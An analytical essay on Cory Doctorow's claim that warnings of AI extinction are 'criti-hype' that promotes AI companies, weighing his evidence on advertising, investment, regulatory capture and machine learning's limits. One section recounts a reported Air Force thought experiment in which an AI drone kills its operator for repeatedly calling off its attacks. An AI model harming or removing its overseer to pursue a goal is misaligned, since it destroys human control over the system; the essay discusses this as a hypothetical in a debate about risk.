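# Cory Doctorow's argument that warnings of AI doom are hype

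## What criti-hype means and how Doctorow came to use the term

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts its sellers' claims about its power without testing them and presents that power as a danger. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021, and the writer Cory Doctorow soon adopted it. Doctorow now applies it to warnings of extinction risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) kills or permanently disempowers humanity. He argues that people who give these warnings repeat the AI industry's boasts and so help sell its product. He also argues that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is not coming, and that the harms AI already does deserve attention instead.

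Doctorow is a Canadian-British novelist who wrote *Little Brother* (2008) and a digital rights campaigner who worked for years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. He has written the blog Pluralistic since 2020. He usually criticizes monopoly, and this shapes how he uses Vinsel's term "criti-hype". Vinsel's interest in hype has a different background. According to Places Journal's profile, *Lee Vinsel*, he and Andrew Russell wrote *The Innovation Delusion*, a book against the obsession with new things, and founded a research network called The Maintainers.

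### What the charge consists of

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, describes Vinsel's idea as criticism that "both needs and feeds" the hype around its target. Doctorow described it similarly in Pluralistic's *Criti-Hype* in February 2021, saying that such criticism depends on keeping up an aura of devastating power around an oversold product. The charge is that critics accept the seller's claims about what the product can do without testing them, and that their criticism then helps the seller, because a product frightening enough to need restraining sounds worth paying for.

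Sharma's example is software marketed as able to read emotions from faces. Much of it relies on the theory that each feeling has a uniform outward expression, which psychologists have repeatedly rejected. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use such software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma objects that this worry might lead to a ban on emotion detection at protests but leave it in use in hiring and other police work. The worry would also lend a senator's authority to the makers' claim that their products can read emotions at all.

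Merkley was presumably sincere and had nothing to sell, but that doesn't clear him of criti-hype. The charge concerns what a criticism asserts and brings about, so a critic's honesty or financial interest can't settle it. Doctorow's 2021 post starts with a more cynical case, that of technologists who confess to being evil geniuses and hope the audience will remember the word "genius". He borrows the phrase "prodigal tech bro" for them from the writer Maria Farrell. His other examples don't require cynicism. Some AI scientists overpromise by warning that their work will soon put masses of people out of a job. Other people agonise over whom a self-driving car should choose to hit, which assumes that such cars will make reliable, fine-grained judgements and that the only problem is which ones they should make.

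Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education at Monash University, suggests how criticism might help a seller. In NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a commentary on a later essay by Vinsel, he argues that many firms in his field aim to develop the idea of a product far enough to attract investors, and may never deploy it widely. Sustained criticism, in his view, keeps attention on the idea, even if it makes the product sound dystopian. He admits that he is tempted to write about emotion detectors and brainwave headbands because they make good subjects for a critique, though hardly any schools use them. His explanation is plausible, but neither he nor Doctorow measures the effect of criticism on sales or funding.

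Ordinary hype combines the same claim about capability with a promise. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and adds that articles, talks and posts create hype as well as reporting it. Hostile articles can presumably create it too. A critic who wrongly said that online advertising never sells anything would not be creating hype, because advertising salesmen would have no reason to quote her.

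The idea closest to criti-hype is the "wishful worry", the historian David Brock's term for a problem that people would have only if a technology worked marvellously. SuperHi, an online school, quotes three of his examples: what basic income to pay once robots do all the work, how to fight boredom in greatly lengthened lives, and what dilemmas people will face once neurotechnology has turned them into superheroes. Brock contrasts such worries with "actual agonies". Unlike a wishful worry, which someone can raise without criticising anybody, criti-hype is a way of criticising. It also need not concern the future, since Doctorow's main early example is a claim about what two companies were already doing.

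### The quarrel over mind control

Doctorow made the argument before he started using the term "criti-hype". In August 2020 he published a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, which he described on his website, Craphound, as a long critical response to Shoshana Zuboff. Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard, had coined "surveillance capitalism" for corporate power built on tracking people online, largely for advertisers.

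In a thread that Boing Boing reprinted, Doctorow took Zuboff's thesis to be that technology companies have used machine learning to control people's minds, so customers can no longer reward good firms and punish bad ones with their purchases. On this view, the companies' advantage is permanent, and breaking them up would not remove it. Doctorow wrote that he shared Zuboff's alarm but rejected her account of where the influence comes from. He argued that if a search monopoly serves wrong answers, people will believe them, but only because they have nowhere else to look. The disagreement matters because each diagnosis leads to a different remedy, and governments know how to break up monopolies. Vinsel seems to have judged Zuboff similarly. According to UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, he used her work as an example of criti-hype in academia.

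Doctorow returned to the subject in April 2022, after Barack Obama gave a speech at Stanford University about conspiracy theories. In *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, published on Pluralistic, he agreed with Obama that conspiratorial thinking was on the rise and that the big technology companies were largely responsible. He objected to the mechanism, "the algorithm" that supposedly radicalises people. Google and Facebook justify the premium they charge advertisers by saying that machine learning and psychological profiling get past a customer's critical faculties. Doctorow paraphrases the pitch as "Our competition asks consumers to buy your product, we order them to." If Facebook's software can turn somebody's uncle into a follower of QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory, it can presumably also sell him a toy, so a company like Google could use Obama's condemnation in its sales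 literature.

Doctorow gives several reasons to doubt the companies' claims about their power to persuade. He points out that Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. He says the companies lie about how many advertisements they show, to whom and at what price, and finds it odd that critics trust them only when they say the advertisements work. He also cites a long line of people who claimed to control minds, from Mesmer to the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and considers them all frauds or fools. He had told CJR, in *How can we fight surveillance capitalism?* (2020), that everyone who claimed to have built a system of lasting persuasion was "either kidding themselves or the rest of us".

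These are good grounds for suspicion, but none of them settles the matter. One manufacturer of soap and nappies may have little to gain from more advertising because nearly every shopper already knows it. Lying about how many advertisements were shown is evidence of bad character, but it doesn't tell us how the advertisements affect the people who do see them. A history of charlatans makes the next claimant less credible, but it is not a test of whether his device works.

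Doctorow's rival explanation is that surveillance is good at finding people. It helps a seller of cheerleading uniforms reach cheerleaders, and a seller of quack remedies reach people who already distrust vaccines. He blames that distrust on regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve its leading firms. People who watched regulators let addictive opioids onto the market have a reason to doubt the same regulators about vaccines. Despite his phrase "mind-control ray," Doctorow therefore accepts that the companies' systems help conspiracy theories spread. The remaining dispute is whether the systems change people's minds or only find people who are ready to believe.

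### The Facebook voting experiment

Doctorow takes his numbers from an experiment that Facebook ran on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. He says the company enrolled 61 million users without their consent to see whether it could get them to vote, and that 280,000 people voted whom the experimenters had expected to stay home. He puts the total effect at 0.39%, or 4.29 extra voters in an average precinct of 1,100, and concludes that Facebook is deeply unethical and not very good at mind control.

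The figures are inconsistent, because 280,000 is about 0.46% of 61 million, not 0.39%. Doctorow has combined two separate results.

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that randomly divided adult American users who opened Facebook on election day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message urging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a running count of people who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had done so. Some 611,000 saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records. Users who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than users who saw no message. The message without faces made no difference to turnout.

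The 0.39 is therefore the direct effect on people who received the message. The 280,000 is an estimate of how many additional people voted because a close friend had received it. Bond and colleagues put the direct effect at about 60,000 votes, which brings the total to 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. These estimates come from comparing groups, not from predicting which individuals would stay at home.

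The estimate of 60,000 direct votes looks low for 60 million recipients because the researchers treated users they could not match to voting records as unaffected. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains the method. The researchers multiply the effect by the number of recipients they matched, then divide by the share of the country's voters whom the records cover, about 40%. For 2010 that gives roughly 0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40, or 60,000. If the message had worked equally well on every recipient, it would have produced nearly four times as many direct votes, but Bond and colleagues did not think they could assume that.

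Doctorow also expected the effect to wear off with repetition, as the novelty of most psychological stimuli does. Jones and colleagues had already repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. They found a direct effect of 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44, and estimated that it produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 indirectly. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment at least partly because the new sample included people who never opened Facebook on election day. After correcting for this, the researchers put the effect at about 0.35 points, which they could not distinguish from the earlier result. Appeals to vote also tend to have less effect in presidential elections, when people are already hearing them.

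His claim that American elections are not decided by margins of 0.39% is weaker. Bond and colleagues mention that in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, less than 0.01% of those cast there. Doctorow does concede that 280,000 votes in a single state could have swung several recent elections. To tip a result, a company would have to show the message mostly to one side's supporters. Nearly everyone got it in 2010, but the company decides who sees what.

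The corrected figures mostly support Doctorow's view of mind control. James Fowler, who led the study, told Corbyn in *Facebook Experiment Found to Boost U.S. Voter Turnout* that door-knocking can raise turnout by about 8% and e-mail by 1% or less, which puts Facebook's message near the bottom of the range. About four-fifths of the estimated votes came through close friends, who probably knew each other offline. That looks like ordinary social pressure, helped by a website. Still, the experiment is a poor test of what advertisers pay for. Users in each group saw essentially the same banner, on one day, and no software predicted which appeal would persuade each person. The small effect of such a crude message doesn't show that years of targeted advertising have a small effect too.

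### The difficulty of true warnings

Suppose a company advertises that one spraying of its pesticide kills every insect in a field, and a beekeeper warns that it will kill the bees. The beekeeper has repeated the company's claim about the pesticide's power, and a farmer with a beetle problem may even buy it because of the warning. But if the pesticide works as advertised, the beekeeper has done nothing wrong. Anyone who gives a true warning about a powerful technology is in the same position, so a critic isn't guilty of criti-hype just for accepting the seller's claim and helping the seller. The charge holds only if the critic didn't test the claim or the claim is false.

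A critic can have one of those failings without the other. A beekeeper who never checked what a pesticide does has been careless, but the pesticide may still kill the bees. Showing that a critic failed to test a claim discredits the critic's argument, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. That requires evidence about the technology. Sharma can provide it for emotion detection, because psychologists have studied faces and feelings for decades, and Doctorow can provide some for Facebook.

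Doctorow appears to accept the point in principle. His remedy for criti-hype in 2021 was to understand what a technology can and cannot do, and in 2022 he put the burden of proof on whoever claims an extraordinary power. That is a sensible default for judging a company with a record of lying to its customers, but it is only a starting point before one examines the evidence.

Writers have since applied the word to AI. Vice built a podcast about AI doom around Vinsel's essay, and in 2023 Doctorow made the charge against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk in Pluralistic's *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*. Not everyone who uses the word checks whether the technology is as powerful as claimed. The UMBAU essay applies it to a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The essayist considers the letter's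 central claim evident nonsense because ChatGPT is a text generator with no consciousness. But the letter was about minds that might "eventually" outsmart people, which the limits of one chatbot in 2023 do not rule out.

Some of the AI industry's opponents also distrust the habit of dismissing claims about AI as hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, argue that calling AI hype, or calling talk of doom advertising, is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. They point to visas revoked because AI tools flagged someone's speech, and to jobs already being lost to AI. They worry that critics intent on deflating a product will underrate what it does. Extinction warnings are especially hard to check, because they mostly concern machines that nobody has built yet.

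## The claim that doom warnings help AI companies raise money and shape regulation

Some of the best-known warnings of extinction come from people who sell AI, and Doctorow began with them. In a March 2023 post on Pluralistic, he found it strange that Sam Altman would fear what OpenAI was making, and suggested that the fear might be a "shuck", or con. He imagined the boast behind it as "Luckily, I am a wise steward of this thing, so it's fine." He accused Elon Musk of doing the same. Musk had invested in OpenAI and kept warning that AI would destroy people unless they tamed it. By Doctorow's account, Musk also hoped to persuade regulators that chatbots could replace every human moderator at Twitter.

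Together with two longer posts from later that year, this gives an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone who warns that a product could destroy humanity implies that it is immensely powerful.
2. Investors and customers who believe this value the company more.
3. The company presents itself as the safe steward of the danger and so gains a say over the rules.
4. Critics and reporters who repeat the warning advertise the product for nothing.

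### The drone that killed its operator

In June 2023 news outlets reported on a US Air Force simulation that never took place, in which an AI drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking its targets. The story came from a conference speech by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Hamilton later said that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the scenario possible (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*).

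Doctorow discussed the story in Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*. He admitted that it was an odd thing for a colonel to make up, since it seems like a good argument for closing the colonel's department. His explanation is that an AI that threatens the human race is "powerful and therefore valuable". He reasoned that a drone must be very clever to work out that a particular person in a control tower stands between it and its goal, and that once someone had fixed its flaws, it might find lines of attack that a human would miss.

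The episode is good evidence that reporters will repeat a frightening claim about AI before checking it, but poor evidence that anyone made money from the claim. Hamilton was not selling drones, and Doctorow names nobody who bought or funded anything because of the speech. Carelessness on Hamilton's part explains the story about as well as a commercial motive does.

The post also compares two criticisms of AI, which helps the argument more than the drone does. Doctorow argues that if the problem with AI is that it makes too many mistakes to drive cars or decide who gets bail or credit, the companies lose their lucrative uses and are left with work like padding out recipes for search engines. If the problem is instead that AI will soon be too powerful, today's mistakes look temporary, and the companies' valuations can survive until the investors cash out. An executive who has to face some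 criticism would therefore rather hear that the product is too powerful than that it doesn't work.

Altman's public worries from this period fit the comparison. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, collected them in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* in April 2023. Altman feared large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks and, in the worst case, "lights out for all of us", all of which would require a capable product. He also made a claim very close to the boast Doctorow had imagined for him, telling ABC News that other developers would not put on "some of the safety limits that we put on it".

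### Why fear need not put investors off

Companies usually play down the dangers of their products. Asbestos manufacturers, for example, had no reason to advertise lung disease, because it didn't make asbestos a better insulator. Extinction warnings are different because the danger comes from the intelligence that AI companies are selling, so the warnings can also promote the product. Arms dealers are in a similar position, since their customers want weapons that are dangerous.

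In June 2026 Doctorow described the sales pitch to Salon. He imagined Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asking Gulf states for money that could otherwise rebuild a bombed gas terminal. Why would you need a terminal, they ask, "when I'm about to make God? Just listen to my critics". The critics Doctorow had in mind include anyone who treats AI as an extraordinary technology, for instance by calling it uniquely immoral.

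Warning investors that AI could kill everyone can make financial sense as a pitch. Suppose an investor comes to believe that there is a 10% chance of this happening, whatever she does with her money. Her AI shares and her stake in a gas terminal would both become worthless, so the risk lowers the expected value of each by 10% and gives her no reason to prefer the terminal. If the warning has also convinced her that AI will be more powerful than she thought, she should buy more AI shares. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, jokes that if Google is building a digital god that could kill us all, you should put your pension into Google stock. The calculation changes if the warning leads to a ban or heavy legal liability, which would hurt the AI shares but not the terminal.

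Eliezer Yudkowsky is the one good historical example of someone who warned of doom and helped the industry raise money. He founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, then decided that superintelligence would kill everyone by default and devoted himself to warning people about it. According to Konstantinou, Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak, and went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the financier Peter Thiel, who invested $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major investor. Google later bought the company for at least $400 million. Altman has quipped that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people at most valuable work.

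This shows that talk of superintelligence can attract founders and money, but not that the warnings attracted them, since Yudkowsky's audience heard about the promise and the danger together. Thiel was also making a small bet on an obscure idea, whereas an investor today can look at a company's revenue. Richard Seymour, who makes his own version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), can fairly point out that the warnings haven't hurt business. But business would also have grown if the warnings made no difference and customers found the software useful. Doctorow offers no comparison that would show whether the warnings helped.

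### Replacing workers as the main pitch

In his later work, Doctorow gives doom a smaller part in AI companies' pitch to investors. Willison (2025) quotes a talk in which Doctorow says the companies promise investors that an AI will do your job, and that your boss will fire you, keep half your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Doctorow says "That's it" and calls this the $13 trillion growth story, a figure he takes from Morgan Stanley.

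He told Salon that companies need a story because a share is a claim on future earnings. Investors therefore pay much more for a dollar of profit at a growing company than at one that has stopped growing. Once a company has sold to nearly everyone it can reach, it risks a sudden fall in its share price. Its executives, who hold shares, become poorer. The company also loses a cheap way to buy other businesses, because a growing company can pay with new shares and a stagnant one needs cash. On this account, a bubble can form without stupidity or even unusual greed.

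Doctorow develops the point in his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. According to Kirkus Reviews, he reads claims that AI will transform work as a coded message to investors to treat mature companies as young ones. One of his examples, which doesn't involve predictions of doom, is General Motors, whose Cruise self-driving cars depended on remote staff. He thinks the carmaker's executives were gambling that investors would start to value an old manufacturer like a technology company, and that insiders could sell their shares at the peak if the gamble failed.

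Doctorow estimates that the AI bubble doubled from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion in about a year. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (2026), he argues that someone can think AI is a good investment without believing that it works. Investors only need to believe, he says, that a salesman can persuade bosses to fire their staff, and that someone else will own the shares when the bosses want their money back.

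Doom talk now serves mainly to support what Doctorow calls inevitabilism, the insistence that a technology can develop in only one way. A manager who hears that AI will transform every company and that holdouts will be left behind may buy an unreliable system today because she expects a much better one next year. A forecast of superintelligence encourages her whether the forecaster welcomes it or fears it. Doctorow had already grouped the two camps together in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*, written in November 2023 after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Commentators described the affair as a battle between people who wanted to slow AI down for safety and people who wanted to speed it up. Doctorow thought both sides held the same strange belief about where the software was going. He complained that critics started by accepting the AI safety crowd's "self-serving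 marketing claim" that their software was about to become self-aware.

But the two groups tell the manager different things. Yudkowsky and co-author Nate Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. They believe people can stop superintelligence, which is the opposite of inevitabilism, and under their ban there would be no better system next year. A warning supports the growth story only if it ends with something like "so we had better build it first". Doctorow told Salon that he saw no need for a moratorium on AI, so the people he accuses of advertising the product would do more to keep it off the market than he would.

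### Licences, truces and safety bills

Doctorow argues that doom warnings lead to regulatory capture, though he writes less about this than about share prices. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* he wrote that the story of existential risk lets executives demand licensing rules. These might prohibit open-source competitors, whose models anyone can copy and adapt, or let companies that had fallen behind catch up with a better-marketed product.

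In another version of the theory, Doctorow (2026), in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, calls the warnings a "regulatory capture gambit" by the companies that run the largest data centres. On this account, each company has to keep spending because its rivals do, and government intervention would let them all stop. The aim is a truce among these companies, whereas the licensing rules of 2023 would have handicapped some of their competitors. Other writers make regulation their main concern. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers extinction a less immediate danger than the possibility that the people building AI will decide how they are governed.

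OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gives these suspicions some support. In May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, and had argued in 2022 that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Calling for regulation in general while trying to weaken proposed rules can look as if the company wants to write its own. But OpenAI could have held both positions honestly, because the European high-risk category covered uses of existing software, such as hiring, while Altman was asking for controls on much stronger systems.

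California's SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with this claim, because the warnings helped produce a bill that OpenAI opposed. The 2024 bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all signed a statement the year before that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Konstantinou notes that many in the industry nevertheless resisted the bill, which the governor vetoed.

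Doctorow's defenders can answer that a company wants only the rules it has shaped. That may well be true, but if supporting a bill and opposing it both count as signs of capture, neither is evidence of it. If a company backed a rule that outsiders would enforce and that would burden it more than its rivals, that would be evidence against the theory. Musk came somewhat closer to this than Altman did. He supported SB 1047 although it would have covered his own company, xAI, but he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI and may have been glad that the bill would cause trouble for OpenAI.

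The industry's interests conflicted again in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development of powerful models. Doctorow jokes that the best customers of the chipmaker Nvidia were now demanding that everyone stop buying its products, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suddenly remembered that the chips ran ordinary cloud software. The episode also counts against the idea that fear sells AI, because Huang had as much to gain from spending on AI as almost anyone, yet he played the technology down once the fear threatened his sales.

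### Warnings from outside the companies

Many people with no AI product to sell gave the same warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Ball still thinks the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity on everyone else. The dates weaken that view, but they are less of a problem for Doctorow's argument, because a company can use a warning it didn't invent.

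Weiss-Blatt has a different reply. She argues that Yudkowsky and others sell panic and earn their income from it. That is a reason to be wary of an institute that depends on donations from frightened people, but it does not show that the institute promotes OpenAI, whose work Yudkowsky wants to ban.

Doctorow accepts that some people who warn of AI doom mean what they say. In April 2026 he shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the techniques behind today's AI and now runs a project to build a safer kind. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*, a post about the event on his Tumblr account (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026), he called Bengio "very smart, and very accomplished" and recognised "kindred spirits" among the "AI doomers". He also described worrying about intelligent AI as "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy", and presumably sees Bengio's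 worry as a distraction.

### Whether the executives believe it

Doctorow has also changed his mind somewhat about the executives. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, he pictured them holding flashlights under their chins and saying "AI" in spooky voices to frighten the public. Three years later, in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, Doctorow (2026) pictured them locked in the bathroom with the same flashlights, frightening themselves. He thinks this explains how a company can hire a sales force for business customers while panicking over a 10% chance that its product will end humanity.

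A few days after that post, Doctorow responded to the writer Cal Newport, who had rejected the marketing theory. Newport argued that what the executives had said and done over many years showed that they sincerely believe in the danger. Doctorow granted that Newport had a good case and that there were real believers. But he thought they shared their boardrooms with cynics who repeat the story because it helps the share price, and that each group believes it is using the other. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can assign any executive to either group. As with Senator Merkley's worry about emotion detectors, though, the executives' sincerity doesn't settle whether their warnings help the companies.

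Better evidence comes from how the companies talk in public. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, as quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press and admit their fear in private. If he is right, the companies were playing down the danger in public, which they would be unlikely to do if warning of it were their best sales pitch. But he is only one witness, and Solnit reports that some people thought even his resignation was a publicity stunt. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that AI companies are open to accusations of marketing and regulatory capture, but thinks their warnings deserve a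 hearing anyway.

A warning that a model is too dangerous to release can also be a boast about its abilities, even when it comes from staff. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, got a great deal of publicity, and released it nine months later. Employees who own shares have a reason to tell investors that their company has built something astonishing. But a company earns nothing from customers on a model it withholds, so this is an expensive way to advertise. Outside testers with access to the models could do more to establish whether such warnings are justified than guessing about motives can.

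Even if every executive were a cynic, the warnings could still be true. Suppose a roofer tells every household on your street that their roof is about to fall in. If you thought your roof had a 5% chance of collapsing before he knocked, you should still think so afterwards. You would have reason to lower that estimate only if he were more likely to say this about sound roofs than about rotten ones. Similarly, if Altman would talk about extinction whether or not it was likely, a listener should ignore what he says about it and look at other evidence. The marketing argument can justify disregarding the executives' testimony, but it gives no reason to think extinction less likely than it seemed before they spoke.

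## Doctorow's reasons for dismissing extinction risk, and the replies

Doctorow dismisses extinction risk partly because he sees the warnings as salesmanship and partly because he doubts the technology. He has held since 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, that the methods behind today's AI cannot produce a general intelligence, however much anyone improves them.

### Horses and engines

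In *Full Employment*, a July 2020 column for the science-fiction magazine Locus, Doctorow called himself an AI skeptic and said he was baffled by anyone who wasn't. He said he could no more see continuous improvements in machine learning leading to a general AI than better horse-breeding leading to an internal combustion engine. The column was mostly about jobs, and he didn't explain the comparison. By 2023 he had changed the engine to a locomotive, and on page 149 of *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* he writes that "no horse is going to foal a locomotive".

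Doctorow gave his reasoning in November 2020 in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, which describes machine learning as a tool for statistical inference that finds correlations in a body of examples. A phone records that its owner usually types "darling" after "hey" and suggests the word next time. A doorbell camera learns from labelled pictures which shapes usually go with the label "face", then warns its owner about a face in melting snow. Doctorow calls such systems theory-free because they hold correlations but no account of their causes, so they can't detect their own mistakes. If police stop Black people more often, they will record more crime among them, and a program that learns from the records can't detect that the policing produced the pattern. He also borrows an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who saw one man wink at another and had to ask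 to find out whether it was flirtation, aggression, a tic or dust in the eye. Doctorow concludes that statistical inference can approximate comprehension but doesn't lead to it, and that all the leading definitions of intelligence include comprehension.

In the same column, Doctorow compares machine learning to a blacksmith beating metal. People understood pistons and knew that gases expand long before the internal combustion engine. A superb blacksmith could perhaps have hammered out a working piston, but only by throwing away many that didn't fit, and the engine would have been halting and unreliable. Reliable engines required casting and machining. This comparison is better than the one with the horse because evidence can test its claim that better statistical inference will keep producing unreliable results.

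The breeding analogy can't establish a limit on machine learning, and it is an awkward way to illustrate one. Natural selection kept whichever animals left more offspring, and over hundreds of millions of years it turned simple sea creatures into people who can interpret a wink. A blind, incremental process can therefore sometimes produce comprehension, though this doesn't mean machine learning will.

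Besides, although horse breeders never produced a locomotive, engineers did. Extinction warnings don't depend on any particular method, so if language models are a dead end, the horse-breeding analogy is a reason to expect the danger later rather than never. Doctorow could fairly answer that nobody should worry about a machine nobody knows how to design. It therefore matters a good deal how far existing methods can go.

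Those methods have changed since 2020, but Doctorow still describes them in much the same way. Miessler (2025), a blogger who admires much of Doctorow's work, quotes him in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* as saying that all AI does is "calculate the most probable word to go next". Miessler takes this as proof that Doctorow doesn't understand AI, but never explains what is wrong with the description.

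A better reply is based on how developers train the models. A large language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so at that stage the words it rates as probable are those a person would probably have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and they adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. After enough of this, the most probable next word is one that tends to lead to a right answer, whether or not a person would have written it. "Word-guessing" still fairly describes how the model produces its output, but it is little guide to how good that output can be.

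### Whether a dangerous machine must be conscious

Doctorow's November 2020 column discusses comprehension until its last paragraph, where he denies that "consciousness will fall out of" better statistics. Since then he has usually treated superintelligence as a machine that becomes conscious. In November 2023, on Pluralistic, he wrote that both camps in the AI debate expect more computing power and data to turn a next-word predictor into "a conscious being", which will inevitably become a "superbeing". In September 2026 he was still mocking the fear that the word-guessing program would "awaken and devour the human race".

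But consciousness is about whether a system feels anything, and the people who fear superintelligence mostly fear what it would do. In Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment, a drone kills its operator because the operator keeps calling off its attacks. A program that ranked plans by the number of targets destroyed could choose killing the operator without hating anyone.

Doctorow already believes that things without minds can be dangerous. In March 2023, on Pluralistic, he adopted the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "Slow AIs", artificial lifeforms that keep doing the wrong thing even when the people nominally in charge try to steer them. Three years later, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, he called limited liability corporations an imminent risk to the human race. He presumably doesn't think corporations have feelings. He could reply that a corporation gets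 its cunning from its employees, who are conscious, while software has no such source. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about what software can do by itself.

Doctorow came close to this subject in November 2026. In *Separable*, he recalls that Thomas Edison toured America with a phonograph and live performers, hiding both behind curtains to test whether audiences could tell which was playing (Doctorow, 2026). They couldn't, because they had never heard a performance without a performer, but after a few more recordings they learned to notice the hiss. Doctorow argues that people likewise mistook chatbot prose for the work of a mind and have since got better at spotting it. "No one is home inside the AI," he writes. He accuses AI companies of burning money on "flash demos" to attract more, and describes their recent results in mathematics as mathematics without mathematicians.

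Doctorow may well be right that AI has no mind. But the phonograph still filled the hall with music, and a proof, unlike a recording, has no hiss that people can learn to hear. If each step follows from the last, the proof remains correct after the novelty wears off.

Doctorow also accepts that people might be able to build a mind. In the November 2023 post he calls himself a materialist, meaning that he thinks whatever makes him himself is the result of physics and chemistry. Since he doesn't believe in a soul, he thinks something people make might replicate that process. He therefore gives up the most sweeping reason for calling machine intelligence impossible, and the remaining disagreement is about how and when it could be built.

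He goes on to argue that, because he is a materialist, he finds "the material lives of people today" more urgent than self-aware software. This argument uses "material" in two different senses. Materialism, the belief that minds are physical, doesn't settle whether to worry first about this year's insurance claims or about a catastrophe that might come in ten years. Someone who rejects materialism could share Doctorow's priorities, and concern for people's material lives could also extend to anyone an AI killed in 2040.

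### What the models can do now

Doctorow's early view of what the models could do relied partly on Matthew Salganik, a Princeton researcher whom he cited in March 2023. In Freedom to Tinker's *Can ChatGPT—and its successors—go from cool to tool?*, Salganik describes trying to use ChatGPT to review a manuscript for a journal. He first wrote his review in the usual way, then asked ChatGPT about the paper, hoping for anything that would make him change the review. He spent about an hour converting the manuscript to plain text and had to enter it in chunks because it was too long for the system. ChatGPT returned summaries and general remarks about common statistical mistakes. A second attempt, with an older model and advice from a specialist in writing prompts, went slightly better but still produced nothing he could use.

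Salganik's test was sensible, because writing the review first kept him from mistaking fluent text for insight. But it involved only one reviewer and one paper. Salganik also warned that language models were improving and might do better later, which Doctorow left out when he quoted the failure.

The models have since improved enormously, most visibly in mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. The determinant of an n × n table is a sum with one term for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column, and half of the terms have a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. The number of terms grows very quickly with the size of the table, but a shortcut known for a long time computes the determinant in about n³ steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut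 for the permanent, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there isn't one.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic proved that any method of computing the permanent by additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant c. For large enough n, this exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released a separate proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic had already proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed.

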